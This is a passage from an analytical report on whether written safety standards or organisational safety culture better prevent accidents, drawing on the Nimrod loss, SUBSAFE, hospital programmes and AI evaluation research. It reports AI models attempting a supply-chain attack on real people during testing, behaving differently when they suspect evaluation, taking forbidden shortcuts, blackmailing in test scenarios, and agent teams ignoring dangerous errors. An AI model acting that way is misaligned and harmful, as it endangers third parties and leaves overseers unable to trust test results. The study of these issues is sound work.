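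A company testing driverless cars could follow a rule requiring a backup driver in every car and still leave much of the danger in place. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had put a human operator behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but the operator was looking away from the road. Kroll and colleagues argue that people generally make poor backups for automation, because someone who is not actively in control becomes complacent and loses track of the situation. Backup drivers do prevent some crashes, however.

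### Targets, scope and clutter

A company can also aim at a measure instead of what the measure stands for. Economists use the term Goodhart's law for the way a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it, since they can often do so without improving anything else. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test in which the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model, which did not reduce the risk. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

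Sometimes the standard is sound but covers the wrong thing. Until recently, outside testers of AI models usually received only the final version, shortly before its public release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, points out that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI could have submitted every finished model to flawless outside tests and still had the incident. Many risks also depend on company procedures that testing a model does not reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, with access like an employee's, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

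The remaining problem is paperwork that crowds out safety work. *Safety clutter* (Andrew Rae, David Provan and colleagues, 2018) defines clutter as procedures, documents and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operations safer. Clutter builds up when people have to enter the same information on two forms, when a rule for dangerous work is also applied to harmless work, and when instructions become more detailed than the job requires. It tends to grow because adding a form after an accident seems responsible, while a manager who removes one risks being blamed for the next accident.

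In *Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022), Jop Havinga, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire and Rae studied a likely example of clutter, the "Take 5" card, which is a short written risk assessment that a worker completes before starting a task. On a large construction project, they compared periods when managers enforced the cards, made them optional or banned them. The cards took up workers' time, but the researchers found no evidence that they improved planning, made workers more careful or helped managers learn about hazards. Workers who defended them tended to think the cards helped somebody else. The study relied on interviews and observation, so it could not rule out a small effect on accidents.

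### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out in the lower fuselage of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that had just refuelled in mid-air over southern Afghanistan. The crew could not reach the fire, and no automatic firefighting system covered that area. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Britain's armed forces had not lost so many people in a single incident since the Falklands War of 1982.

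In 2009, an independent review led by the aviation lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe (Risktec, *The folly of ‘paper safety’*). Design changes in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had each contributed to the danger. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) wrote that the pipes were at 400 degrees and called the loss an accident waiting to happen.

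The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before the aircraft was lost. BAE Systems, which had inherited the role of manufacturer, wrote the first two phases. A Ministry of Defence project team completed the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to an extract from the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

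The safety case identified the fatal hazard at least in part, but Haddon-Cave says that the risk that destroyed XV230 was among the 40% that were not closed off or properly mitigated. The safety case also failed to address the lack of a fire-suppression system in a bay where fuel was close to intense heat. The RAF's board of inquiry found that it rated fuel leaks as "improbable", although the fleet had been having about 40 a year. The ground crew who repaired those leaks could easily have corrected the rating.

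Haddon-Cave found that the engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Those who did work on it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. To people who assume this, an unresolved hazard looks like unfinished paperwork rather than a reason to ground the fleet. Reorganisation and budget cuts also left the ministry with less attention to spare.

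The checks that should have exposed the gaps were mostly formalities. Officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation. According to the review, BAE had given its customer the misleading impression that it had completed the task, and QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports. Auditors of military safety cases generally checked whether people had followed the process, and seldom checked whether the argument was right.

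The Nimrod safety case also had faults that went beyond individual carelessness and were typical of military safety cases at the time. Haddon-Cave lists a dozen such shortcomings. Consultants who might never have seen an aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, so a reader could hardly tell which mattered, and they set out to argue that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be. Safety clutter and symbolic compliance reinforced each other, because the length of the documents made it look as though someone had thought the risks through.

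Some of these criticisms were already in print. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard that outside consultants were writing railway safety cases and that audits "tended to chase paper trails". It published its findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod case began. The air force did not learn from the railways' experience, although supporters of standards argue that writing a lesson down lets everyone use it.

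The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. That conclusion is believable even allowing for hindsight, because it takes no special foresight to see that fuel should not be able to reach a very hot pipe.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Buyers of AI systems could make a similar mistake by treating an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which is evidence of a process, as evidence about the product. Each of the standard's requirements leaves open a question that might matter more to them.

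| What the organisation must do | What the auditor can confirm | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which activities the system covers | The scope is in writing | The team that trains the models is outside it |
| Set criteria for acceptable risk and assess its AI systems against them | The criteria exist and staff applied them | The criteria tolerate serious harm |
| Select controls, compare them with the 38 in an annex and justify omissions | There is a list with reasons | A control that mattered is missing for a poor reason |
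| Assess the effects of its AI systems on people and society | There is a dated assessment | Nobody foresaw how the agent would fail |
| Audit itself and correct problems | There are reports and follow-up | Nobody looked for the worst problem |

The second row probably matters most for autonomous AI. A company could decide to accept one accidental deletion of a customer's files in every thousand tasks, document the decision, test its agent and find a rate of one in two thousand. It would have managed the risk as the standard requires, but if its customers ran a million tasks a day, the agent would still delete someone's files about 500 times a day.

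Several large companies hold certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covered four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Microsoft and Google have announced certificates for some of their AI products. A buyer needs to check each certificate's scope, because a certificate for a cloud service does not necessarily cover how another company trained the model that runs on it.

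An incident in July 2026 illustrates how a certified company can still have an unsafe model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Anthropic's certificate would normally still have been valid, and the incident did not contradict it, because the auditors had never attested to how a model would behave. But at their next visit they could ask whether the company had recorded the incident, looked for the cause and corrected it. A certificate is probably more informative about such follow-up than about the danger of any model.

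### What safety benchmarks measure

Developers often report how their models score on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A standard could require the model itself to reach a minimum score, but this would help only if the score measures safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability. They collected the scores of several dozen models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most, and used each model's position on it as a general capability score. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order).

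Many safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. MT-Bench, which researchers then used to measure how well a chatbot matched human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 between ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues warned of "safetywashing", in which a company presents a more capable model as a safer one. If a standard required a rising score on such a benchmark, a developer could comply simply by training a larger model.

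A safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful, because a model that understands its instructions better may cause fewer accidents. MT-Bench was also easy to criticise, since it measures helpfulness in conversation and hardly anyone would now offer it as proof of safety. Later work has examined tests closer to the dangers of autonomous systems, and the results are more mixed.

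Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for agents, using models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, presents records of what an agent did and asks the model whether each was unsafe. Its headline score, called F1, combines recall, the share of unsafe records that the model flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In R-Judge 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would therefore have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives

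F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records but scored only 0.702, barely more than a program that read nothing. A developer aiming for a high F1 could do well by training its model to flag every record as unsafe.

How closely R-Judge tracks capability also depends on the scoring method. Wang and colleagues found that F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records a model judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16. In a separate set of fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak documents, models that did better on tests of knowledge tended to behave worse. The claim that safety scores merely measure capability is therefore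 too simple for agents.

Safety benchmarks for supposedly the same concept also often rank models quite differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. This could be because a concept has several parts and each test covers one, but in some cases the label looks wrong. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test for social bias, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, and it is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model.

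This is a more practical problem for standards writers than the one Ren and colleagues found. A clause requiring developers to "test for bias" or "test agent safety" would let each developer choose the benchmark on which its model looked best. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that policymakers should not rely on benchmark results alone as assurance of safety.

### Models that suspect a test

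Relying on even a valid test means assuming that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the figure from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure comes from a single test and shows only that the model raised the possibility, which would be harmless if the model then behaved as usual.

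Anthropic's own figures suggest that a model's belief that it is being tested can change how it behaves. The company used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether this belief had shaped a substantive choice. It had done so in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three recent models, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The essay mainly criticises Anthropic for saying little about how the behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

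Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI and found that all six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. One would expect the opposite if models behave better when they suspect a test. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for moved the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The models apparently did badly partly because they had guessed the wrong purpose.

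A small experiment with another Anthropic model fits this explanation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. If the numbers hold up, Fable 5.2 would fail a standard that allowed cheating in no more than 10% of attempts if tested without that line, and pass if tested with it.

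A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave more dangerously. When AISI's researchers recreated the July incident in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it frequently attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even if the model seems to have believed that nothing was real.

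To correct for the problem, a regulator would therefore need to know how each model interpreted the test's purpose and how that affected its behaviour, because subtracting a few points from every score would not work. Without this information, a developer can run every required test honestly, report every result and still not know how its agent will behave for customers.

### What a better standard could cure

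Supporters of standards can fairly reply that these are faults of bad standards and bad practice, and that abandoning written requirements would fix none of them. Haddon-Cave took this position after nearly two years investigating the Nimrod. He called safety cases "invaluable tools in modern risk management" and recommended that the ministry keep them but change how they were written. He wanted them to be short, easy to read and in proportion to the risk, and written with help from the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming that the aircraft was safe.

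The reply is most convincing where a standard doesn't cover the real risk. Engineers filled one such gap in ISO 26262 by writing ISO 21448. A standard for AI developers could likewise require them to give outside evaluators access throughout development, as Apollo proposes. But someone has to notice the gap first, and with a new technology that may not happen until there is an accident.

A better standard could also remove rules found not to affect the hazard, and research into whether rules work can lead to more demanding ones. For example, many companies appoint a devil's advocate to question a decision, but Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which this had limited effect when the others knew the dissenter was only playing a role. They think it matters more whether the organisation has agreed in advance to treat a concern as decisive, instead of arguing about it each time. A standard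 could require this by making the organisation name a person who can stop a release.

Better testing only partly solves the problem of aiming at the measure instead of at safety. If R-Judge averaged a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe ones, the program that always answers "unsafe" would score only 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Using several tests and keeping the questions secret would also help, although secrecy can fail. Manheim and colleagues note that OpenAI had secret access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Evidence from real use is harder to game than any test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. But no standard can stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested, and better models will probably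 get better at recognising tests.

Safety clutter limits all these improvements, because nearly every one adds a requirement. A committee could set a maximum length for safety documents or review old clauses before adding new ones. It would have to resist the natural urge to write another rule after each accident.

Symbolic compliance is the hardest fault to fix by rewording a standard. A standard can call for evidence that is harder to fake, such as interviews with the people who do the work, but a company that wants only the certificate will look for the easiest way to satisfy that requirement too. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) surveyed companies in China that all held the same quality certificate, ISO 9000. Those that expected their customers to check on them and penalise failures used the standard more in their daily work. The survey relied on managers' own answers and shows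 only an association. But because all the companies were certified to the same standard, its wording cannot explain why some used it more than others.

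## Whether a safety culture can be measured and built

Supporters of the second view would expect companies with the same certificate to differ because of their own culture, not only because of their customers' checks. That claim has little practical use unless researchers can tell a good culture from a poor one before an accident, and companies can improve a poor one. Most of the evidence comes from factories, hospitals and nuclear plants.

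### What a safety climate survey contains

Nobody can observe values directly, so most researchers survey safety climate instead. According to Zohar and Luria (2005), staff use policies, procedures and everyday practice to work out what their managers really want, and a shared climate exists when they reach similar conclusions. The climate of a work group can differ from that of the whole organisation, so a team may be careful even if the company is not.

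Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those then operating. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site and received 2,876 usable responses. Respondents rated 110 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers kept 60 of these for their main analysis. The 60 statements covered nine topics, including these five:

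| Topic | Example statement, paraphrased | Average for the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | The station routinely rewards people who report nuclear safety issues | 5.07 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | I am not afraid to tell my supervisor about my mistakes | 5.81 |
| Questioning attitude | Staff promptly report conditions that could affect safety | 5.93 |
| Priorities | Nuclear safety comes before production goals here | 5.98 |
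| Personal responsibility | Raising safety concerns is part of my responsibility | 6.54 |

Nearly everyone agreed with the statements about personal responsibility, and the answers had little to do with how well a plant ran. An AI developer that asked its engineers whether they cared about safety would probably learn equally little. Questions about what happens to people who report problems are more useful, because colleagues can give different answers without looking bad.

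The figures from Morrow and colleagues imply that differences between plants accounted for only about 6% of the variation in individual responses. The rest came from disagreement among colleagues at the same plant and from the imprecision of any questionnaire. With about 46 respondents per site, the averages were stable enough to compare plants, but five interviews would provide very little information about a plant's culture. An auditor who speaks to a handful of staff at an AI developer has the same problem.

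### Climate and accidents

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled earlier studies. Accidents and injuries had a correlation of −0.39 with the shared safety climate of a group or organisation, so they tended to be rarer where the climate was better. Their correlation with individuals' own perceptions of the climate was only −0.14. Squaring the first figure gives about 0.15, so shared climate statistically accounts for roughly 15% of the variation in accidents and injuries. The rest reflects everything else, including machinery, the type of work and luck.

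Group climate was more strongly linked to accidents taken from medical or official records (−0.42) than to accidents workers reported themselves (−0.21). Only two samples used workers' own reports, but the pattern suggests that the link does not arise simply because contented people answer every question favourably.

Christian and colleagues also compared two kinds of safe behaviour. Group climate correlated at 0.59 with voluntary safety work and at 0.40 with obeying mandatory rules. These estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference, but they fit the second view, on which culture should matter most where no rule applies.

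However, many researchers compared a climate survey with injuries that had already happened. A worker who saw a colleague lose a finger in March will probably rate the managers lower in June, even if their behaviour has not changed. This is reverse causation, in which the accident changes the climate but the researcher concludes that the climate caused the accident.

In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) sorted studies by whether the injuries happened before or after safety climate was measured. Injuries predicted a group's later climate (a correlation of −0.29) slightly better than climate predicted later injuries (−0.24), although Beus and colleagues call the difference very small. Staff's perception of management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries (−0.30) better than climate as a whole did, and more consistently across studies than most other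 parts of climate.

Even when a safety climate survey comes before the injuries it predicts, this does not establish that a poor climate caused them. A factory with old, unguarded machines may have resentful staff and frequent injuries every year. A survey there would predict next year's injuries, but replacing the machines might do more good than improving the climate. Some questionnaires also include statements about how dangerous the job is. Beus and colleagues found that irrelevant content of this kind made the link between past injuries and climate look stronger.

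Morrow and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying one closely regulated industry. They compared each plant's average score with its records for 2010, the year of the survey, and for 2011.

| Plant record | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 (could be chance) | −0.36 |
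| Harmful events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (could be chance) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Accidents to staff | 0.01 (could be chance) | −0.25 (could be chance) |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Plants with better scores tended to run better, and for several measures the link also held a year later. But the researchers surveyed each plant only once, so they warn against concluding that culture caused the difference.

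The accident rate was the only one of the 11 records with no significant link to the overall score in either year. As at Texas City, injuries to staff were a poor guide to how well people controlled the main hazard. An AI developer validating a climate survey should therefore compare the scores with failures to control the main hazard, such as agents getting round access controls, rather than with its general record of workplace incidents.

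### When more reported errors mean more safety

Studies that count accidents depend on people reporting them. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries may go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. A poor safety climate could therefore cause more injuries and also make workers less likely to report them.

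Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, encountered this problem in hospitals in the 1990s. She expected better-led nursing units to make fewer mistakes with medication. Among the eight units she studied, the better-led ones recorded more mistakes, and the highest rate was about ten times the lowest. She concluded that nurses in the well-led units were more willing to discuss errors, while nurses elsewhere hid them for fear of blame.

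Suppose one unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The records would show 16 errors in the first unit and 8 in the second, so the second would look safer although it makes twice as many errors. A hospital that gave managers a bonus for low error counts would reward the manager of the less safe unit. Edmondson's study covered only eight units, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens, but it does show that a count of reports can be misleading.

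Where people send a report also matters. In the nuclear study, plants where staff saw less of a questioning attitude had more allegations made to the regulator, both in the same year and in the next. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people may go to the regulator when they lack confidence in the plant's own procedures. A large number of complaints to outsiders is therefore more likely to be a bad sign than a large number of internal reports, which can be a good one. If a regulator fined AI developers for each near miss they disclosed, it would mainly punish the developers that report openly.

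### Experiments with supervisors

The best way to find out whether climate affects safety is to change it at some workplaces and not at others. The psychologist Dov Zohar did this by changing what supervisors talked about, in an experiment he describes in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (2002). Researchers repeatedly interviewed workers about their recent conversations with their supervisor and counted how many had concerned safety. Each supervisor received the figure weekly. Their managers received it too, and used it to make clear that safety had a high priority.

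Supervisors who received feedback began to talk about safety more, and their workers wore hearing protection more often and had fewer minor injuries, according to *Managerial Support and Feedback Consequences on Behavioral Safety Maintenance*. Groups whose supervisors received no feedback showed no comparable change. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) presents three such experiments, with similar results at an oil refinery and two food factories.

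*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) reports a randomised study of an even lighter treatment. Supervisors in one group received two individual feedback sessions on how they combined safety and productivity in daily conversation, based on reports from seven to nine of their workers. The other supervisors received none. Afterwards, climate ratings and safety audit results improved in the first group.

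These experiments are the strongest evidence that a company can change its safety climate deliberately, and that doing so changes behaviour. They also support Andrew Hopkins's argument that structure shapes culture. The supervisors changed what they said after their managers began to look at a number, even though nobody had tried to change their values. A safety standard could require the same measurement, although supervisors might learn to mention safety in every conversation without meaning it.

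The main weakness of the experiments is their scale, since they dealt with visible, repeated acts such as putting on ear protection, and most lasted for months rather than years. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn note that only a handful of researchers had tested ways to improve safety climate, and that most had worked through supervisors. Their paper *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* reports a health-care experiment that used designated safety agents and activities at several levels of the organisation. Climate and behaviour improved, but how well the organisation carried out the programme affected the results. In a literature review for the nuclear regulator, the American laboratory PNNL called for more attention to how organisations create and maintain a safety culture.

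### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

A programme in Michigan's intensive-care units had a much larger target. Doctors there often give drugs through a catheter in a large vein, and bacteria that enter along it can cause a dangerous blood infection. The physician Peter Pronovost and colleagues taught staff how to prevent these infections, put the necessary supplies on one cart and introduced a short checklist. Staff could stop a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Teams discussed every day whether each patient still needed the catheter, and received their infection figures monthly and quarterly.

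Infections fell from an average of 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months, as quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero in three months. The power to stop a colleague probably changed the culture most, because in many hospitals a nurse would not normally interrupt a doctor. The article speculates that Pronovost's team succeeded by winning the doctors' commitment, whereas in Ontario the government ordered hospitals to use the surgical checklist. About 90% of the Ontario hospitals that supplied their checklist used a standard version unchanged, which suggests that few teams felt it was theirs.

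England's health service then tried to repeat the result in about 200 intensive-care units, in a programme called Matching Michigan. Julian Bion and colleagues reported in 2013 that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. Because the units joined in stages, the researchers could also look at those still waiting to start. Infections were already falling in those units, and the fall did not speed up after the training. Bion's team concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend, since English hospitals had been under pressure for years to reduce infections.

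The Michigan study had no comparison group, so a similar trend could explain some of its result. If the English researchers had used the same design, they would have credited the programme with a 60% reduction. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, who observed English units during the programme, found that some staff saw it as one more instruction from above. This fits the idea that a programme needs local commitment, but the English units may equally have had less left to gain.

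In 2012 Jill Marsteller and colleagues reported a randomised trial in 45 American units, some of which started the programme while the others waited. Infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter-days in the units that started first, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in those that waited. The units that started first had more room to improve, but they also ended with a lower rate, so the programme probably prevents infections in places that have not already dealt with the problem. The trial does not show how much of the effect came from better teamwork and how much from having clean equipment within easy reach.

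### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963, the American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving trial in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, the reactor had shut down, and ice had blocked the air lines the crew needed to empty the ballast tanks and surface. The Navy also found that it lacked reliable records of how shipyards had made and tested many of the joints. Within the year it set up a programme called SUBSAFE.

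The programme's only purpose is to keep water out of the submarine and to let the crew recover if it gets in. For every part that affects either, the shipyard must supply what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a test result or a material certificate. An engineer's assurance that the part is sound does not count. The Navy does not certify a submarine that lacks this evidence, and an uncertified submarine is not allowed to dive without restrictions.

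The Navy also divided authority among three groups. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has accepted. A third group checks whether everyone has followed the rules. In the *Challenger* decision, by contrast, managers with a schedule to keep could overrule the engineers. Navy staff also take yearly training that covers the loss of the *Thresher*, so people born decades later know why the paperwork is required.

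According to Navy testimony to Congress in 2003, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion*, in 1968. The *Scorpion* did not have SUBSAFE certification, because the Navy had postponed the work needed for it so that the submarine could stay in service.

At the earlier rate of loss, the Navy would have lost about 20 more submarines by now. SUBSAFE does not account for all of that difference, because early submarines were primitive and the Navy also improved its designs, training and navigation over the same period. Still, the record is good enough that the programme very likely helped. It is also a rare example of an organisation staying strict for decades without a new disaster prompting it.

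A long fraud at a supplier shows the limits of the programme. In 2021 the former head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted to falsifying strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. The false results covered more than 240 batches between 1985 and 2017, and the foundry gave them to the Navy as the evidence it required. A strong culture in the main organisation does not automatically extend to its suppliers, and an AI developer that relies on outside firms for training data or testing faces the same difficulty.

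Zohar's experiments, the Michigan programme and SUBSAFE each dealt with a specific hazard instead of safety in general, and none began by asking staff to adopt new values. In all three, someone regularly measured what people did, the results went to those who could act on them, and senior people treated the results as important. In Michigan and the Navy, particular people could also stop the work.

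A company could put almost all of this in a written standard, which narrows the gap between the first two views. But the English hospitals used much the same methods as those in Michigan and gained little beyond the improvement already under way, so copying the features of a successful programme does not guarantee success. Researchers also write less about failed programmes, some of which probably had the same features.

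### Culture in AI and self-driving teams

There is much less research on the culture of AI teams. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people about how they look for ways an AI system could cause harm. The interviewees included the safety lead of a large self-driving company, an engineering manager and several consultants. The researchers had approached 37 people, mostly through personal connections, and two of the eight wanted to see the questions beforehand to get approval to speak.

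All eight considered this work important, but only one described a formal process that the company tracked. Formal processes existed mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, tight schedules and small budgets hindered the work. One company knew of specialised software for the task but would not pay for it, so its team used spreadsheets. Some organisations had discouraged staff from looking for hazards at all, because a company that knows about a danger is easier to blame for it.

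Culture also affected who took part. One team left its designer out of discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". In another case, engineers withheld details from colleagues working on safety, whom they did not consider technical enough. More encouragingly, one company paid staff a bonus if a failure they had predicted in writing later happened. That rewards foresight, although it could also give someone a reason to let the failure happen.

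Eight interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and the study predates today's software agents. But the answers suggest that these people cared about hazards and were held back mainly by a lack of time, money or authority, which are all matters of organisational commitment. Thorough analysis takes time. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted an established hazard-analysis method to three AI systems. For one of them, software that controls insulin injections, the lead author met the researchers monthly for eight months.

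*Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations* proposes a just culture that relies on indicators such as how accurately a self-driving car's software perceives its surroundings, how plausible its predictions are and how often the automated system disengages. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the team investigates the cause together instead of assigning blame.

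The proposal addresses the problem Edmondson found. If managers treat every disengagement as a failure, a test driver may wait too long before taking over from the software, and the disengagement figures will improve while the car becomes more dangerous. Wagner and Gittleman argue for their proposal but don't compare companies to support it. A company could test the proposal by introducing it in half of its teams and comparing how many planted faults each half reported.

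There appears to be no published survey of safety climate among the staff of companies that train advanced AI models. Recent work covers related subjects. For example, *Safety First* (2026), which draws on Edmondson's later research, measures whether employees feel safe offering ideas to colleagues and relates this to whether they use AI tools at work.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' risk culture from their published documents, so the grades measure what a company has written about its culture. The paper gives xAI 50% for risk culture, partly because the company's framework mentions surveying employees. The passage it quotes is about employees' forecasts of AI progress, such as future benchmark results, not whether they feel able to report a problem. xAI receives 75% for its "speak-up culture" because the framework promises anonymous reporting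 and protection from retaliation.

A developer could run a real survey cheaply by putting Morrow's questions to its staff, with "release dates" in place of "production goals", and having an outside body collect the answers and publish the averages. The nuclear industry surveyed nearly all its American plants in two months. Repeated surveys could show whether staff thought the release schedule was increasingly taking priority over safety, though one survey would not prove that a developer was safe.

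### Teams of AI agents

AI agents now do much of the work at AI developers, often in teams, and a survey of human staff would not capture how those teams behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that act responsibly alone also do so together, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each team had one project manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

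In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

The software could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety goal. Even if it chose perfectly, the average cost would be

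(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

Staying within $1,000 meant treating only 14 patients and missing at least half of the sepsis cases, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

Teams generally gave less weight to safety than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, a team's detection rate for sepsis cases was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. With two older models, the difference was five points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from a team's results on a different task.

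Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders often fail to help in an emergency. Each programmer focused on its own part. Teams tested the finished software less often, so they found fewer of its dangerous errors. When they found one, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

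The researchers then tried changing how the teams worked. The table gives the estimated improvement over an ordinary team across all five models, and how much of it could be explained by the agents testing, finding problems and fixing them.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 | 84% |
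| Team with a group chat | 13 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with both the specification and the lead | 32 | 62% |

Before dividing up the work, the project manager wrote the safety specification, which set out the safety requirements for the whole system. It made the programmers more cautious in their own parts but did not make them test the whole system more often. The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the finished software and could change any file. Naming a lead restored checks of the whole system. Using both the specification and the lead worked most reliably, although for one model this only partly closed the gap on the news task.

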